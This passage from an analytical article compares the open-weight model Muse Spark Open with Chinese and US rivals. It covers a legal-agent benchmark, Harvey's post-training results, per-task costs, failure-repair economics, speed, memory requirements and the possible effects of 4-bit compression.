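Muse Spark Open came second of 33 models and first among the open-weight ones. It passed almost twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. It led Kimi K3 by 12.1 points, GLM 5.3 by 10.4 and Qwen3.8 Max by 9.6. If the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points, and only the lead over Qwen3.8 Max would fall within it. Because they attempted the same tasks, the correct margin is narrower, so luck is unlikely to explain any of the three leads.

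This result supports AFP's "in some cases outperforms" claim better than Meta's lead on MCP-Atlas does, because Meta didn't choose or run this test and the tasks are private.

However, the whole leaderboard looks odd. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have the two highest scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, yet here they pass only 11 and 8.5 tasks, fewer than GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3. Either these models are surprisingly bad at legal work or, as seems more likely to me, the test depends heavily on something that general ability doesn't provide, such as a habit of covering every point a checklist might include.

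The scoring rule also magnifies small differences. Suppose each task has 30 criteria and a model's chance of meeting one doesn't depend on the others. A model that meets 96.3% of them, as Gemini 4 Argon does, would pass about 32% of tasks, and one that meets 93.5%, as Kimi K3 does, would pass about 13%. Their actual scores are close to this, at 27.1% and 12.9%, so a difference of less than three points in the share of criteria met can double the headline score.

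Muse Spark Open doesn't fit this pattern. Vals AI lists the five models that met the highest share of individual criteria. Qwen3.8 Max is fifth at 93.85%, and Muse Spark Open isn't on the list. It therefore seems to have met no more of the criteria than Qwen3.8 Max, yet it passed 11.5 more tasks. This is probably because its failures were concentrated in a few tasks. If it produced nothing usable on those, it would miss many criteria but lose only a few passes. A missing document is easier to notice than a missing clause, so a law firm might prefer this to work that is nearly always slightly incomplete.

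Using more tokens may have helped Muse Spark Open. It used about 22 million per task, three times as many as Kimi K3. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer model, used 32 million and passed only 14 tasks, so more tokens aren't enough by themselves.

The harness could also affect the scores. Vals AI made several changes to Harvey's harness, such as adding compaction for long attempts that would otherwise fail. Models that write a lot, including Muse Spark Open, probably gain the most from compaction. Vals AI warns that its scores aren't comparable with those from its earlier version or with Artificial Analysis's separate run of the benchmark.

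### Harvey's training experiments

Harvey has used the same benchmark both to train and to test models. Its earlier study with the AI hosting company Baseten, *Post-Training Open Legal Agents With Baseten Research*, says the benchmark was meant from the start to be a shared public test and to support research on agents that do long legal tasks.

Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* introduces Tenet, a version of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that Harvey later post-trained with another hosting company, Fireworks AI. Harvey used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. According to Fireworks AI, Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out tasks as the original Kimi K3. It also did better on agentic benchmarks that weren't part of its training, with no significant loss on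 tests of legal knowledge. Harvey improved the harness at the same time, so the gains aren't due to training alone.

In November Harvey and Baseten extended this approach to four US open-weight models. After post-training, Muse Spark Open met every criterion on 30.3% of tasks. *Harvey AI評測新突破 法律代理測試通過率首度衝破三成* (何, 2026) reported this as the first pass rate above 30% on the benchmark.

Vals AI scored the model as Meta released it at 25.00%. With that as a rough baseline, the training would account for 5.3 points of the 30.3%, or about six more tasks in 120. The two harnesses differ, so the true gain could be quite a bit larger or smaller.

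The same baseline allows a rough comparison with Kimi K3. Almost doubling Kimi K3's 12.92% would give Tenet, its legally trained version, slightly less than 26%. On these figures, Muse Spark Open is about level with Tenet without legal training and four or five points ahead with it. Kimi K3 gained much more from its training, but it started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

The November study also found no significant gain in how often a grader preferred the trained model's work, which is compatible with the higher pass rate. With 30 independent criteria per task, raising the pass rate from 25% to 30.3% requires meeting about 96.1% of the criteria instead of 95.5%. That is roughly one extra criterion in every five tasks, which someone comparing two long legal documents could easily miss. A small study can miss a real improvement, so this result doesn't rule one out, but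 it does make the 30.3% weak evidence that lawyers would notice a difference.

### Have US open-weight models caught up?

Harvey concluded from the November results that US open-weight models "have caught up". That understates Muse Spark Open's position on this benchmark, because it was already ahead of the Chinese models on Vals AI's leaderboard before Harvey trained it.

The statement is much too broad for US models in general. Beam and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL each passed fewer than six of the 120 tasks on Vals AI's leaderboard, while every Chinese model in the table above passed at least 14. Post-training may have greatly improved some US models, but Chinese models can be given the same training, as Tenet shows. A fair test would give Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 the same training and run them in the same harness.

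The statement also doesn't apply to other kinds of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 67% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, open or closed, in Artificial Analysis's version 5 results. But it passes fewer than half as many tasks as Muse Spark Open on the legal test.

### The standings in early December

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most important Chinese model to appear since Meta's release. It scored 46 on version 5 of the index, two points ahead of Meta's closed Muse Wonder. It would also be at least 14 points ahead of Muse Spark Open if that model scores no higher than 32. But Moonshot had not released the weights when Artificial Analysis published the score on 27 October. Without them, nobody can download the model, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of models that a company can run itself.

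Chinese models still had the highest general scores among downloadable models in November. By 9 November, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 had risen a point to 33. Muse Ember, Meta's low-priced closed model, scored 36 that day. Anyone who wanted a better general model from Meta than Muse Spark Open had to use one that Meta hosts.

In October, Muse Spark Open's nearest Western competitor was Mistral Large 4, which had been one point behind on version 4.3 of the index. Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on version 5, but the two models can't be compared on that version without a score for Muse Spark Open. On the legal test, Muse Spark Open has a fairly clear lead, with 25% against Mistral Large 4's 17.5%.

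Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a new American competitor to Muse Spark Open, on 1 December, and it is too early to say which model is stronger. The companies' own launch tables won't settle the question. A higher score for Ergo on the same version of the index, at similar reasoning effort, would be good evidence that it had taken the lead. That wouldn't make Meta's October claim of "the most capable US open-weight model to date" false, since the claim covered only models that existed at the time.

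## Cost and speed

Muse Spark Open can be the better choice even though other models score higher, because many jobs are easy enough for all of them. A company that sorts 10,000 customer emails a month gains little from a model better at research-level physics. Lambert thinks Meta's model should be "good enough" for much of the current demand for open models. For such work, cost and speed matter more than a few points on a benchmark. Muse Spark Open is cheaper and faster than GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, but DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash is cheaper still.

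### Price per token and cost per task

Companies that host models charge for each token the model reads (input) and writes (output, including its reasoning). The day after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts for Muse Spark Open, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

The cost of a task is the number of tokens times the price per token, so a model with a low token price can still be expensive if it writes a lot or takes many steps. Artificial Analysis gave this reason in August for comparing models by cost per task, according to 华尔街见闻's *机构Artificial Analysis：DeepSeek V4-Flash运行成本全球最低，仅为Claude Fable 5的1/105*. The firm calculates cost per task as a weighted average over the tasks in its Intelligence Index.

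Much of an agent's cost can come from rereading. At every step, the harness sends the model the whole record so far, most of which the model has already processed. Hosts can store the results of that processing and charge much less for the repeated text, which is called "cached" input. Franzen (2026) points out in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that an agent working on one software project may read far more cached text than new text.

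Suppose an agent takes 25 steps, each adding 8,000 tokens to the record, and writes 40,000 tokens in total. The table uses the hosts' usual prices for Muse Spark Open and DeepSeek's peak-hour prices for V4.1 Flash.

| Kind of token | Number | Muse Spark Open | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached input | 2,400,000 | $0.36 | $0.01 |
| New input | 200,000 | $0.25 | $0.06 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.17 | $0.05 |
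| Total | | $0.78 | $0.12 |

Without a discount for cached input, the same task would cost $3.42 with Muse Spark Open. Four of the five hosts listed a price of $0.15 per million cached input tokens. Nebius listed none, so it's worth checking whether it offers a discount before running agents there.

### The launch figures

Aleinikov reports Artificial Analysis's launch measurements for the first three models below. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* and describes an update DeepSeek released in October.

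| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Output tokens per second | Reasoning effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Spark Open | 39 | $0.84 | 102 | xhigh |
| GLM 5.3 | 45 | $2.01 | 67 | max |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | $2.00 | 43 | Probably max |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 45 | $0.26 | 230 | max |

The setting for Kimi K3 is an inference from August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the model at max.

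Muse Spark Open costs less than half as much per task as GLM 5.3, although their token prices are almost the same. Aleinikov attributes this to Meta's model writing about half as many tokens. That alone would lower the cost to about $1.00, so something else must account for the remaining saving of about 16 cents. Fewer steps would explain it, since the model rereads the record at each step.

Earlier versions of both models showed a similar pattern. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.1 wrote 94 million tokens over the whole index and GLM 5.2 wrote 141 million. The estimated cost per task was $0.26 for Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.37 for GLM 5.2.

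The difference in reasoning effort probably makes Muse Spark Open look slightly cheaper by comparison. Meta's closed model Muse Ember costs $0.12 per task at xhigh and $0.14 at max, according to Artificial Analysis. If Muse Spark Open's cost rose by the same proportion, it would be $0.98 per task at max, still less than half of what the two Chinese models cost.

However, Meta's model doesn't use fewer tokens on every kind of work. On Vals AI's legal test, it used three times as many as Kimi K3. At the usual hosted prices, its 22 million tokens per task would cost at least $3.30, even if nearly all of them were cached input, so the $0.84 figure isn't a useful guide to the cost of legal work.

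Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. Kimi K3 cost about $0.86 per task in August and $2.00 in October, probably because Artificial Analysis added longer agentic tasks in between. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 rose from $0.26 to $0.60 per task when the index moved to version 5.

### Cheaper Chinese models

Aleinikov's title calls Muse Spark Open "the cheapest to run", which is true of the three models in that article but not of open-weight models in general. The original DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied with it on the index at launch and had much lower token prices. According to Franzen, DeepSeek charged $0.15 per million new input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, and twice as much at peak hours. Even at peak prices, Flash would have to use at least 3.5 times as many tokens as Muse Spark Open to cost as much.

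The comparison is worse for Meta with the October update, which scored six points higher than Muse Spark Open on a minor revision of the same index version, at less than a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. The update generated 210 million tokens over the whole index, against a median of 140 million for comparable models, but its tokens are cheap enough that this hardly matters. On cost, I see little reason to choose Muse Spark Open over it for general text-based work. Muse Spark Open still accepts audio and video input and has a large lead on the legal test, and some customers want an American model.

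Qwen3.8 scored 40 on the index, one point above Muse Spark Open, so it would be better value for general work if it cost less than about $0.84 per task. If it cost somewhat more, the choice would depend on how much its extra successes are worth.

ModelIndex.ai lists Muse Spark 1.3, a closed Meta model that scored nine points higher, at the same token prices as Muse Spark Open. People who don't need the weights therefore save nothing per token by renting the open model from a host.

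### When failures are expensive

A cheap model can become expensive if someone has to repair its mistakes. If each failure costs F dollars to repair, the expected cost of a task is

task cost + failure rate × F

In Meta's Terminal-Bench results, Muse Spark Open failed 23.6% of attempts and GLM 5.3 failed 16.1%. If repairing a failed attempt costs F dollars, the expected cost per task, using Artificial Analysis's figures for the cost of running each model, is 0.84 + 0.236F for Muse Spark Open and 2.01 + 0.161F for GLM 5.3. GLM 5.3 is cheaper when F exceeds 1.17/0.075, or about $15.60.

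| Cost of repairing a failure | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0.84 | $2.01 | $2.00 |
| $5 | $2.02 | $2.82 | $2.75 |
| $15.60 | $4.52 | $4.52 | $4.34 |
| $50 | $12.64 | $10.06 | $9.50 |

At $60 an hour, about 16 minutes of a programmer's time costs $15.60. Many coding failures take longer than that to find and fix, so GLM 5.3 would often be cheaper than Muse Spark Open for a software company, despite its higher bill. Kimi K3 has a lower break-even point against Muse Spark Open, at about $13.50 per failure.

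This calculation is only illustrative because the costs are averages over the whole Intelligence Index, while the failure rates come only from terminal tasks. The break-even point also depends heavily on the gap in failure rates, which Terminal-Bench measures imprecisely. A gap of 5 points instead of 7.5 would raise the break-even point to $23.40, and a gap of 12 would lower it to $9.75.

Qwen3.8 failed 18% of attempts in Meta's table. By the same method, if a failure costs $15.60 to repair, Qwen3.8 is cheaper as long as it costs less than about $1.71 per task.

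When software can detect a failure automatically, the obvious fix is to retry. Retrying Muse Spark Open once after a failure would bring its average cost to $1.04, about half the cost of one attempt with GLM 5.3. If the attempts were independent, about 94% of tasks would succeed by the second try. The true figure would be lower because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly. Retrying also doesn't help with mistakes that nobody notices, which can cost far more than $15.60.

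### How long a task takes

Muse Spark Open finishes writing sooner than GLM 5.3 because it generates more tokens per second (102 against 67) and uses about half as many tokens. If GLM 5.3 writes 40,000 tokens for a task in about ten minutes, Muse Spark Open would write about 20,000 in a little over three minutes. Total time would differ less proportionally, because an agent also waits for its tools, for example while a project's tests run.

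These speeds depend on the servers running each model. Aleinikov's key takeaways don't name the hosts, and the choice of host can matter more than the choice of model. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the original DeepSeek model at 23 tokens per second on one host and 52 on another, whereas Artificial Analysis measured 230 for the updated version. For Muse Spark Open, NVIDIA advertises up to 600 tokens per second for each user on its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked processors. That is a hardware seller's best case, but it shows that the model's speed isn't fixed at 102.

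### The memory each model needs

People who run a model themselves need memory for all its parameters, not just the active ones. Meta's model ships in a 16-bit format, which takes two bytes per parameter, or more than 1.6 terabytes (TB) in total. Meta also published a compressed version in NVFP4, which stores most parameters in 4 bits.

The compressed model takes up about 493 gigabytes (GB), according to Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026). At exactly four bits each, its 816 billion parameters would take up 408 GB. Part of the difference comes from the scaling factors that NVFP4 stores for each small block of parameters, which raise the average to about 4.5 bits per parameter. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Meta kept at higher precision.

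The rows for Muse Spark Open, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 below use Aleinikov's hardware requirements. The memory figures for DeepSeek and Kimi K3 assume 4.5 bits per parameter.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | About 310 GB at 4 bits | One 512 GB Mac Studio, in principle |
| Muse Spark Open | About 493 GB at 4 bits | Two 512 GB Mac Studios, or at least 700 GB of GPU memory |
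| GLM 5.3 | Less than 1,128 GB at 8 bits | One server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | About 1,580 GB at 4 bits | More than one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs |

Kimi K3 is the hardest to host. GLM 5.3 is closer to Muse Spark Open than it appears in the table, because its row is for 8-bit weights. Compressed to about 4.5 bits per parameter, it would need less than 640 GB and could also fit on two Mac Studios. Meta calls Muse Spark Open "the first model in its class" to run on two of these desktops. That may be true, but it would be due more to Meta and Apple's work on the software than to the model's size.

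### Apple's test on Mac Studios

Apple ran the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open on its Mac Studio computers. The weights alone would just fit into one machine's 512 GB of memory, but running the model takes additional memory, so Apple split it across several machines. The simplest way is to put half the layers on each of two machines, which then run one after the other. The machines can also divide every layer and work at the same time, but then they have to exchange results constantly.

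Two Macs generated 24.99 tokens per second and four generated 36.73, in tests with short outputs and 8,192 tokens already in the model's context. Doubling the machines raised the speed by only 47%. At 25 tokens per second, the 20,000-token task would take over 13 minutes instead of three. Agents often work with much longer contexts, and they also have to wait while the machines process new input.

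Saving money is a poor reason to buy the Macs. Two of them running day and night at that speed would generate about 790 million tokens in a year, which a host would sell for about $3,350. Input tokens would add to that amount, but few people keep a desktop busy all year. Privacy is a better reason, since the documents and code never leave the building.

### Do the scores apply to the compressed model?

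Apple measured speed and power use, but not the quality of the answers. Compression could lower that quality because it rounds the parameters. Four bits allow only 16 codes, and the non-negative values available before scaling are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so 2.4 becomes 2 and 2.6 becomes 3. Most of these errors are harmless on their own, but together they can occasionally change which token the model chooses.

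The rounding used to compress a model may never matter on a short question, but the mistakes it causes add up over an agent's long attempt. If rounding caused one additional fatal mistake in every 500 steps, the model would fail about 18% of the 100-step tasks it would otherwise have finished. A good compressed version may fail far fewer, and the only way to know is to run the same benchmark on the compressed and original versions.

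People who rent the model should also check its precision, because ModelIndex.ai lists Baseten and Nebius as serving a 4-bit version at the same price as the other hosts.
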